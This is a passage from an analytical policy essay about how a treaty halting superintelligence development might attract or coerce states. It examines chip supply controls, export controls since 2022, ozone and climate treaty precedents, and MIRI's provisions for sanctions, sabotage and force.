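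Companies could look for loopholes too. In one scenario from the critique, a laboratory trains several models below the threshold and merges them into a far more capable one, while inspectors see only the paperwork. The critique gives no evidence that merging would work this well. The broader concern about loopholes is sound, though, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less training compute.

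The critique proposes relying on competence and outside checks instead of independence. Its example is China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. An AI treaty could provide local authorities with equipment and training, which would let foreign experts watch them without openly accusing them of anything. Party officials already inside technology companies could enforce the rules, if they agreed with them. The critique also suggests saving copies of a model's weights during training and checking the training logs cryptographically. It is more tentative about giving Beijing more control, which would make local cheating harder but would not help if the national leadership decided to cheat.

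If this analysis is right, Chinese officials could copy the technical methods of a successful British or American regulator, but probably not its independence.

Another objection in the critique is that A Narrow Path doesn't address the danger of states defecting until Phase 1, after the treaty system is in place. China depends on foreign chips now, but it will have less reason to comply as its own industry improves. The critique therefore recommends rewards and penalties from the start, such as access to advanced chips for members and trade restrictions for non-members.

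Gideon Daniel Giftson T, another entrant in the same June 2025 policy sprint that Apart Research and ControlAI hosted, similarly argued that states needed more incentives to sign. The reviewer agreed, in a comment preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, that Phase 0 had a "lack of incentives to join". The remark is brief but fits the plan, in which countries bear the costs in Phase 0 and the benefits from the joint laboratory come in Phase 1. Until then, a country that adopts the measures can offer others little besides its example.

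Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote A Narrow Path, gave feedback on a draft of the China critique. The published version thanks them but does not include a reply.

### If the ban visibly hurts

Other governments would also learn from a ban that went badly. They would quickly notice if companies and researchers left the country and tax revenue fell. The benefits would be much harder to see, because nobody can point to a superintelligence that was never built, and the danger would remain as long as developers elsewhere carried on. Scher and colleagues accept that even their international agreement would mean giving up some useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

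Such an example could undo the effect of other pressure. In the earlier invented case, the chip-importing country joined once the coalition refused to supply non-parties, because it then had 5 points in favour of joining and 3 against. If it then saw a neighbour lose its AI industry and raised its estimate of C from 1 to 3, there would be 5 points on each side and it would stay out.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes in an appendix that the US government ask companies to pause training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, urge other countries to take similar steps, and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. Americans would then not have to bear the cost indefinitely if other countries did not join. But a rival that preferred to keep racing could refuse and wait for the pause to end, and a short pause would reveal little about the long-term cost of a halt. The limit is also 1,000 times higher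 than MIRI's, so the pause would reveal little about what MIRI's treaty would cost.

The value of the demonstration also depends on which country adopts the ban. Canada could show that ordinary businesses can operate under strict limits, but its regulator would have few large training runs to look for, so it would be a weaker test of enforcement. The United States could test both enforcement and cost, but it would also lose the most if the test went badly.

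## Control of chips and markets as a reason to join

A successful national ban would show other governments that they could join a treaty without too much harm to themselves, but it would not reward them for joining. A coalition that controlled the supply of AI chips could reward its members by letting them keep their chips, buy new ones and share computing power. Countries outside the coalition would lose access to new chips and could no longer sell AI services in members' markets. A government might then join even if it thought the danger from superintelligence was exaggerated, as the chip-importing country did in the earlier hypothetical example.

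### What members would keep and outsiders would lose

Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Article V requires each party to put every cluster of more than 16 H100s in a declared site. Private owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

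Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, and sales to non-parties carry a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking equipment need American and Chinese consent, even between parties. The rule for equipment is stricter because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while the equipment can produce chips for many, so a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

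Article VII governs how members use their chips. Inspectors would monitor declared sites continuously, using methods such as cameras and measurements of power use. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The permitted methods include a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable the chips itself.

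Scher and colleagues describe supervised access to chips as a positive incentive to join, and it probably is one for a country that has few chips and wants more. A country that already owns tens of thousands would mostly gain permission to keep using them, with foreign inspectors on site and perhaps an off switch controlled by the United States and China. Its main reason to join would be the supply of future chips.

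Outsiders would lose less than Article I suggests, because they could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would watch for prohibited training. According to notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, members could also ban this remote access, or stop outsiders from using members' AI models. Outsiders lose little by staying out if they can rent computing power, but cutting them off gives them more reason to smuggle chips or make their own, and nobody would inspect those chips.

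Article VI also restricts sales of advanced chips that aren't made for AI. Members could sell them to non-parties only if the treaty's technical body authorised and tracked the sale. The draft defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. A coalition that refused these sales could damage a country's whole economy, though the draft lets the technical body decide how freely to approve them.

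MIRI also proposes technical assistance and help with the costs for poorer countries. The middle-powers plan shares MIRI's ban on importing AI services from non-parties and includes export controls on AI hardware and software. Under that plan, trade restrictions would become more effective as the coalition grows, because each new member would increase the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out.

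The import ban's effects would depend on whether the United States and China had joined. If both had, an AI company in a non-party state would lose most of its possible customers, but if neither had, the members would be cutting themselves off from nearly all the leading AI services. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match either country across all the technology that AI needs, and should not give up valuable partnerships to try. A government that accepted this advice would find it hard to join a coalition that barred American AI.

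### Belfield's agreement on chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes access to chips the main incentive for states to take part in international oversight. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards and check whether states followed them. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would forbid its members to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. This follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't accept international safeguards.

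Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records its transfers. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks for smuggling.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as a way to verify their location.
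4. Members withhold the chips from states that stay out of the agency's scheme.

The first three phases would be useful to the United States and its allies anyway, because they strengthen existing export controls. Governments could therefore begin without deciding whether they wanted the fourth. Belfield also expects states with strict AI rules to have their own reasons for enforcing the agreement. They would not want to send chips to a "compute haven" whose lax rules threatened their security and undercut their companies.

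The controls would affect very little of the wider chip trade. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. MIRI's clause on other advanced chips would give a coalition a much stronger threat, but would also give businesses with no connection to AI a reason to oppose the clause.

Belfield acknowledges several objections. The agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips, might resent a system that allows only some states to have an important technology. China could see the agreement as hostile, and Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China.

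Belfield's proposal also differs from a halt in that a compliant country could use its chips for frontier training, and he suggests that the United States and its allies do this training together. Under MIRI's draft, members could use their chips to run existing models and train small ones, but not to build better general-purpose AI. They would gain less by joining and give up more, so support for Belfield's agreement would not necessarily carry over to a halt.

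### Which countries control the supply

The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. Belfield notes that many steps in making them have one to three manufacturers, while each type of equipment covered by international nuclear export rules has 6 to 59. The table combines his account with those of MIRI and of Scher and colleagues.

| Step | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
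| Designing the chips | Nvidia designs the vast majority | United States |
| Making the processors | TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced ones | Taiwan |
| Making extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML is the only maker | Netherlands |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |
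| Supplying silicon wafers, design software, optics and other equipment | A small number of specialised firms | Mostly Japan, the United States and Europe |

Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run it, so inspectors would have few places to watch. AI chips are also easy to tell apart from phone chips made on the same process because they have much more high-bandwidth memory.

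The United Kingdom and Canada, where ControlAI has had much of its success, control none of these steps and account for only about 5% of the world's economic output.

Some smaller countries have much more leverage. The Dutch government could stop sales of new lithography machines, although TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it has. Taiwan could cut off most new AI chips much faster. If the Netherlands and Taiwan acted with Japan and South Korea, together they could in principle deprive both leading states of the most advanced chips, which would be the strongest form of the middle-powers plan.

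But these four countries have about 7% of the world's output and less than 3% of its people, far short of the plan's threshold of 20% of each. A much larger coalition could meet both thresholds without Taiwan or South Korea and still have little control over chips. The thresholds measure general economic weight, which matters for tariffs and boycotts. A coalition that relied on chips would need another condition, such as ratification by the governments that host TSMC and ASML.

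All four countries also depend on the United States for part of their defence, Taiwan most of all. Most states don't recognise Taiwan, so it couldn't simply ratify the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound, as it has done with the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

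A coalition that included the United States would have every step in the table. The main remaining problem would be China, which is trying to reproduce each step at home. MIRI thinks China's progress is slow, and that if China joined too, it would be virtually impossible for any outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Control of chips is therefore most useful against states that could not build superintelligence soon anyway, and much less useful for bringing in the United States or China, whose cooperation would create most of the leverage.

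### What a non-party could do with the chips it has

A country that is refused new chips still has the ones it already owns. The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the developer achieves.

Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran at full speed, and five years at 40% of it. Scher and colleagues also arrive at two years, but they assume that the developer uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and achieves half of that higher speed.

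Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilization perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about four years. The table gives the same calculation for other chip stocks, assuming each works as a single cluster.

| H100s at 40% use | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
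| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 15 days |

A country with 10,000 chips would gain a great deal from importing more, so a refusal to sell would hold it back. A country with 100,000 could complete the larger run before the coalition's export controls had much effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the smuggled stock in China is between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, which would be enough for that run. Those chips are probably spread among many owners, and a developer would have to bring them together before using them for one run.

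Existing chip stocks should shrink because, as MIRI points out, chips break down with use and become obsolete. Belfield argues that nobody can usefully stockpile them because new generations arrive so quickly. His argument depends on other developers moving ahead and leaving a company with old chips behind. Under a halt, the members would stop training larger models, so a non-party with old chips would not fall behind. With 10,000 old H100s, it could pass the members' training limit in three days. Only physical wear would reduce what its chips could do, and that could take years.

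Better algorithms could make the old chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ in three years. Ten thousand H100s could do that in about eight weeks. A country that waited three years and then trained would finish sooner than one that started a four-year run on the same chips now.

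Progress would probably be slower than that in an isolated country, because the historical rate reflects research around the world, much of it by people with large amounts of compute. MIRI thinks a non-party short of chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. They warn that if such progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and export controls on specialised chips would no longer be enough.

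Letting members keep their chips gives states more reason to join, but it also means that a member that broke the agreement could start a large training run quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to let members keep the hardware partly so that people could go on using existing AI.

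### What export controls have shown since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2024 Belfield judged that the controls had mostly succeeded in limiting China's ability to buy or build such chips, and that smuggling was fairly small. The later estimate of up to 1 million smuggled H100s suggests this was too optimistic.

Chinese companies also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek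 and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. The post is weaker evidence than an official finding.

In November 2026 the US government tried to close this gap. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres with customers in China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements. Washington took four years to get this far. A treaty that covered chip sales but left remote access for later could have the same weakness, so MIRI has good reason to propose putting inspectors in data centres from the start.

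Enforcement has also conflicted with other aims. The US Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ETV Bharat, President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. A coalition's members would be similarly tempted to hold back whenever a state outside the treaty was an important trading partner.

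The controls depend heavily on other countries. The United States acted largely alone at first, but in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own export restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Belfield attributes the producer states' cooperation to shared concern about China's capabilities and to the value of their alliance with the United States. Their rules still differ from American ones. ETV Bharat describes proposals in the US Senate to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

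This is encouraging for a coalition led by Washington, but much less so for the middle-powers plan, which could require the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales to the United States. Belfield gives their alliance with Washington as one of two reasons for their cooperation, but in that case it would be a reason to refuse.

China has meanwhile built more of its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms worked harder on this after the first controls, and that Huawei made significant progress with its Ascend 910C, although Nvidia's chips remained better. In late 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* reports that Washington blocked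 the B30A, while Beijing told Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia hardware and support domestic suppliers.

China would probably have tried to make its own chips anyway, so it is hard to know how much the controls sped this up. American officials evidently worried that they had some effect. In December 2025, weeks after the decision on the B30A, the United States allowed sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to selected Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware reports that officials hoped controlled access would slow China's push for independence.

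Chinese regulators responded to the offer by asking large technology companies how many H200s they needed, and considered limiting imports to companies that also invested in Chinese chips. This may be the closest evidence of how China would respond if a treaty offered it chips. After three years of American restrictions and a sudden reversal, Chinese officials had good reason not to depend on American chips. A coalition's promise of chips would be more believable if it came from several supplier states and did not change with each American administration.

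The effect on Chinese AI is even harder to judge. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, three years into the controls, that China lagged by six months. The controls had not opened a wide gap by then, but the gap might have been smaller without them. Either way, a six-month lag is far too short for a halt meant to last decades.

These controls also differed from a treaty because their purpose was to preserve an American advantage, and China could not get them lifted by accepting limits on its own AI. Belfield makes this point in favour of his agreement, which would at least give China a way to regain access. The record since 2022 therefore provides very little evidence about whether a government would accept a halt to get chips, though it shows a good deal about how chips get past controls.

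### The trade rules that helped protect the ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a better test of whether trade restrictions can bring countries into a treaty. Its parties agreed to cut their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. They also agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later, they agreed to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and to stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

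According to Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, these trade rules removed much of the advantage of staying out. Without them, a country could let others protect the ozone layer and attract the factories that members were closing. With them, a country with few trading partners inside the treaty would still lose little by staying out, but once enough of its partners had joined, it would do better to join too. The protocol made reaching that point more likely because it entered into force only after at least 11 states with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

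Barrett also stresses that the threat was believable. Members gained from carrying it out, because banning trade with outsiders kept CFC production from moving abroad. An AI coalition would have a similar reason to withhold chips from non-parties, since chips could help an outsider build the system members feared. It would have much less reason to refuse ordinary trade, because refusing would cost members money without directly making them safer.

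Trade restrictions only partly explain why countries joined the Montreal Protocol. China and India joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. MIRI's offer of technical assistance and shared costs resembles that fund, though an AI coalition would also have to compensate countries for giving up possible future gains, and nobody knows how large those would be.

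The most important difference is probably how much the leading country had to give up. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if it acted alone. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators. The US government wanted the treaty anyway and needed trade rules mainly to bring in other countries.

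An American government might see a halt in the same way if it was convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone. Otherwise, it would see a halt as a very large sacrifice with no equivalent substitute. The plans offer a partial substitute by letting members keep existing AI and build narrow systems for medicine and other uses. That may be enough for a hospital, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted superintelligence for military or economic dominance.

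AI services are also harder to stop at a border than refrigerators, because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them. An import ban could still reduce a foreign developer's income by keeping it from selling subscriptions in members' markets. Singh reports that Chinese developers already fear that the US government will restrict or ban Chinese models with public weights. Such a ban would keep those models out of many American businesses, but probably not off private computers.

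### How strong a penalty would have to be

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus used a model of climate policy to study how large trade penalties need to be to persuade countries to join an agreement. In his proposed "climate club", members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would choose to join.

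In Nordhaus's model, no region stayed in the climate club without a tariff on non-members. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of only 2 or 3% brought in all or nearly all regions. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff left many outside. Small penalties can therefore produce wide participation, but only when the treaty requires a fairly small sacrifice.

An example with invented figures shows why a halt would be harder. Suppose a country sells goods worth 10% of its economic output to members, and its exporters bear the whole cost of a 3% tariff. The country loses 0.3% of its output. If its government expects AI beyond the treaty's limits to add 2% to output, the tariff would have to exceed 20% to outweigh that gain. For an expected gain of 10%, it would have to exceed 100%, and most of the trade would stop well before the tariff reached that level. Many people in government and industry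 expect advanced AI to add more than a few per cent to output.

Withholding chips could work better than a tariff because it also reduces what a government can expect to gain by racing. Nordhaus's tariff doesn't do this, since a country outside the club can go on burning coal as before. Chip controls are therefore a promising way to bring in countries that have few chips and cannot make their own.

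A climate club or an ozone treaty can succeed with a few countries missing, because the damage depends on total emissions. But MIRI's treaty has to prevent even one superintelligence, so a coalition of 95% of the world's countries could still fail if one of the others had 100,000 H100s and was willing to use them to build one.

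## Sanctions, sabotage and force against states that stay outside

A country still has the chips it already owns after a coalition stops selling it more. If a government with 100,000 H100s ignores the treaty and lets its developers train larger models, the coalition's members have to change its mind or stop the project against its will. Scher and colleagues believe a very worried coalition led by the United States and China could either "integrate" other potential AI developers into the agreement or "suppress" their work enough that it poses no threat.

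Getting a state to join the treaty and removing the danger it poses need different tools. A sanction gives a government a reason to join, because joining would end the sanction. An attack on a data centre removes the danger for a while whether or not the government ever joins, and may well make the government more hostile.

### What MIRI's agreement would allow

Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues applies when one member suspects another of cheating. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Once the Executive Council approves the visit, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI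 hardware, call for sanctions or recommend action under Article XII.

Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that members will wait for a ruling before acting on their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they used as a model, allows ten days for an explanation. But even five days is long enough for some violations, since a developer with 10,000 H100s could pass the draft's training limit in three days.

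Article XII applies to members and non-members alike. It lets any member act when there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to start. The measures become more severe in roughly this order:

1. Members restrict trade, impose economic sanctions, restrict assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
2. They use cyberattacks to sabotage the project.
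3. They intercept or seize its chips.
4. They use military force to disable or destroy the hardware and the facilities that support it.

The draft calls the last three "Protective Actions" and describes them as a last resort. In an emergency, members may skip the first step.

Many ordinary AI projects would trigger Article XII, although refusing to join does not by itself. The draft treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so a non-party would trigger the article if its companies kept training models as large as DeepSeek-V3.

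In its essay on countries outside the agreement, MIRI calls it vital that those with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and would use trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans on them if inducements failed. It cites Article XII as the basis for this, but that article authorises those measures to stop a dangerous project, not to make countries join. Nor does the target have to join for a Protective Action to end. The action must end once the dangerous work has verifiably stopped, the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or the attacking state decides that the threat is over.

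Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave threats of this kind unstated. They make the threats explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what to expect, and because an explicit clause can also set limits. An attacking state must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must keep harm to civilians as low as practical, and may not use the attack as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory or resources.

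The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but this is weak protection against abuse by the United States or China, since each can block the council's decisions. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a council of 15 that decides most questions by majority vote, so no single government could block those decisions to protect itself. The United States and China might be less willing to accept this version.

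Members also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. Non-parties have made no such promise, so the clause does not stop a non-party that is attacked from retaliating.

### Leaving the treaty

A state that withdraws remains subject to Article XII. By then it should also have given up its large chip clusters, as Article XV requires during the 12-month notice period. The draft's precedent is North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 after leaving the NPT. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions even though North Korea was no longer a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that the sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

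This rule would make it harder for a member to leave, but it could also discourage some governments from joining. A country that joined and later left would lose its chips, yet face the same threat of force as a country that never joined and still had them. A cautious government with a large stock of chips might therefore prefer to stay outside and see whether the coalition does what it says it will.

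### How the middle powers would escalate

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori and colleagues propose penalties for dangerous AI research that escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. Members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and the penalty for crossing each one, and would impose the penalties together.

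Acting together is supposed to make the response predictable and spread any retaliation across the coalition. MIRI's draft lets a single member government decide that the evidence is good enough and act. That is faster, but a small state would be foolish to use this right against a large one. The middle-powers plan needs its members to act jointly because none of them could deter the United States or China on its own.

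In the most extreme cases, the coalition would recognise "egregiously dangerous" AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right to self-defence. This wording is meant to fit Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", because training a model isn't an armed attack in the ordinary sense. MIRI also relies on Article 51 in its Article XII, arguing that superintelligence could arrive too quickly for states to wait. A country facing a military strike would be unlikely to accept either argument. The Security Council could do little to settle a dispute involving the United States or China, because both can veto its decisions.

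ControlAI's plans are less specific. Neither Miotti's account of A Narrow Path nor the fundraising post says what the coalition would do if a state carried on despite the sanctions.

### Mutual sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals could restrain each other without first agreeing to a halt. They think AI projects are easy to sabotage, so a state that tried to build superintelligence alone would have to expect its rivals to attack the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist between the major powers, not calling for attacks on AI facilities.

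The proposal *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* extends the idea and describes how such threats might escalate. States would first spy on each other's projects, then threaten to launch cyberattacks, disrupt chip supplies and sabotage infrastructure. In the worst case, they would threaten missile strikes on data centres and the power plants that supply them.

A government can take part in this simply because it fears that a rival would use superintelligence to dominate others, even if it doesn't believe superintelligence would kill everyone. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, so its rivals have a strong reason to threaten sabotage. This fear could motivate officials who aren't persuaded by ControlAI's briefings on extinction.

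Mutual sabotage could stop a rival's project, but it gives nobody a reason to join a treaty. It also wouldn't halt AI development. In its mature form, states would keep improving their AI at a similar, regulated pace and attack only when one tried to pull ahead. If MIRI is right that nobody can control superintelligence, two rivals that advance together would both reach the same disaster.

Deterrence also fails if the target doesn't believe the threat or thinks it can survive the attack. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into separate claims. Probably the most doubtful is that the United States would back down. An American government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting military supremacy would have a strong reason to harden its data centres, move some of them underground and continue despite the threat.

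To prevent this, states in Hendrycks and colleagues' mature version of mutual sabotage would keep their most important AI facilities deliberately vulnerable, and perhaps install off-switches that rivals control jointly. States would have to negotiate both measures, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had a hidden, well-protected site. A stable form of mutual sabotage would therefore need much of the verification that a halt treaty needs, even if the first threats required no agreement.

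*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes placing most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, with each participating country able to halt dangerous work. European states would promote the arrangement by announcing in advance, in "ambiguous but justifiable" terms, when they would intervene. The middle-powers plan calls for exact red lines instead. A developer can work just below an exact line without risking intervention, but a government could cross a vague one by mistake.

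### What each measure could achieve

Some measures mainly give a government a reason to join, and others mainly delay its project.

| Measure | Could it make a state join? | Could it stop the project of a state that stays out? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and embargoes | Yes, if the state needs the members' trade and trusts them to lift the penalties | Only slowly, by taking away money and supplies |
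| Cyberattacks on the project | Perhaps, if repeated failures convince the government that it will gain little | They can delay it |
| Seizing or disabling chips | Perhaps, for the same reason | Yes, until the state replaces them |
| Destroying data centres | Unlikely, since the attack may harden its position | Yes, for longer, but at the risk of war |
| Attracting its researchers abroad | No | Partly, if they are free to leave |
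| Jointly controlled off-switches | No, since the state must agree to install them first | Yes, at once |

In the joining condition, sanctions raise S, the penalty for staying outside. Sabotage mainly lowers G, because a government gains less from a programme that keeps breaking down. In the earlier invented example, the leading state's G was 6, and the terms in favour of joining came to 3, against 7 for staying out. If reliable sabotage cut G to 1.5, the state would join without being any more worried. But the threat would have to be very reliable to remove three quarters of what the state hoped to gain.

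Algorithmic progress shortens the delay caused by destroying hardware. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a country that loses 90% of its chips can recover its old capability in about 2.1 years without any new ones. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* puts progress at roughly tenfold a year once improvements made after training are included, which would cut the recovery to about one year. Isolation would slow the recovery, but at the threefold rate a 20-year halt could still require nine or ten such attacks on a determined state.

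Sanctions can last for decades but take a long time to hurt. A country with 100,000 H100s could finish a very large training run within months, so members might have to use the emergency exception and go straight to sabotage or force. The countries with the most chips are also likely to be among the most able to retaliate.

Sabotage also depends on finding the target. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons network employed around 40,000 people, and *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* says defectors revealed it was about ten times larger than Western intelligence had estimated. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to develop a frontier model. A secret AI project could therefore need far fewer people than the Soviet network, although its chips and power supply should be easier to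 find than its staff. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large projects but are less sure it would notice small groups working on new methods.

Because experts are scarce, governments could also slow a project without force by drawing its researchers away. Losing a few dozen leading researchers could set it back a long way. MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work and offering asylum to people who expose dangerous projects. Scher and colleagues cite a 1992 US law that made up to 750 visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. However, a government that valued its researchers highly enough might forbid them to travel.

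MIRI also warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can build superintelligence before the others react. If other countries learn of this and aren't sure they can stop it, they may abandon the treaty and join the race. Sabotage that usually works might therefore not be enough, because members will keep their own developers idle only if they are confident that it will succeed.

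### Iraq, Iran and North Korea

MIRI takes most of its examples of coercion from efforts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues say these precedents show that states can take such measures, but don't show that the measures will work against AI.

In 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the United Nations set up a commission to oversee the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's failure to comply with the inspections eventually led to a bombing campaign in 1998. Outside powers were still trying to enforce compliance seven years after defeating Iraq, even with inspectors in the country.

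Iran is the fullest example, because other states tried nearly every step on MIRI's list. The Security Council imposed sanctions several times, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from most of them. This is the best evidence in MIRI's account that pressure can produce an agreement. But Iran was already a party to the NPT, and the deal let it keep a civilian nuclear industry. The United States left the deal in 2018, which gave any government considering a similar deal reason to wonder how long sanctions relief would last.

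Sabotage and force did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme either. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but the programme continued, and other states negotiated limits on it with Iran in 2015. In June 2025, Israel bombed many Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow. Later that year, MIRI still described Iran as attempting to develop nuclear weapons, which Iran denies.

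Coercion can also be expensive and unpopular in the state that uses it. *What can middle powers do when the rules based order is disrupted* (Toda Peace Institute, May 2026) describes a war in Iran that is very unpopular with Americans because of petrol prices and rising military costs. A president who had to strike foreign data centres every few years would probably face similar complaints.

MIRI's other model is the sanctions on North Korea, which is an odd choice because North Korea kept its nuclear weapons and did not rejoin the NPT. MIRI also notes that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons. The treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a success by the standard of most treaties, but under a ban on superintelligence, even one such failure would be too many.

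In both these cases and the plans, it matters how much the target needs the states that are pressing it. MIRI expects economic pressure to work because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. Such a country has no equally good alternative if the two act together, but if only one takes part, the other can supply much of what the sanctions remove.

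Dependence may also decline over time, and China, for example, is building up its own chip industry. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* adds that states with the most advanced AI could fear exclusion less, because the AI might help them quickly replace imports. Amadori and colleagues concede that even complete economic isolation may not dissuade a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach. Economic pressure is therefore most promising early on, when the coalition is still small and the evidence of danger is weaker.

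### Whether the United States could break the coalition

A critic of the middle-powers plan pointed out that the United States could press coalition members one at a time, offering each better terms for leaving early, rather than retaliate against the whole coalition. China could do the same by its own methods.

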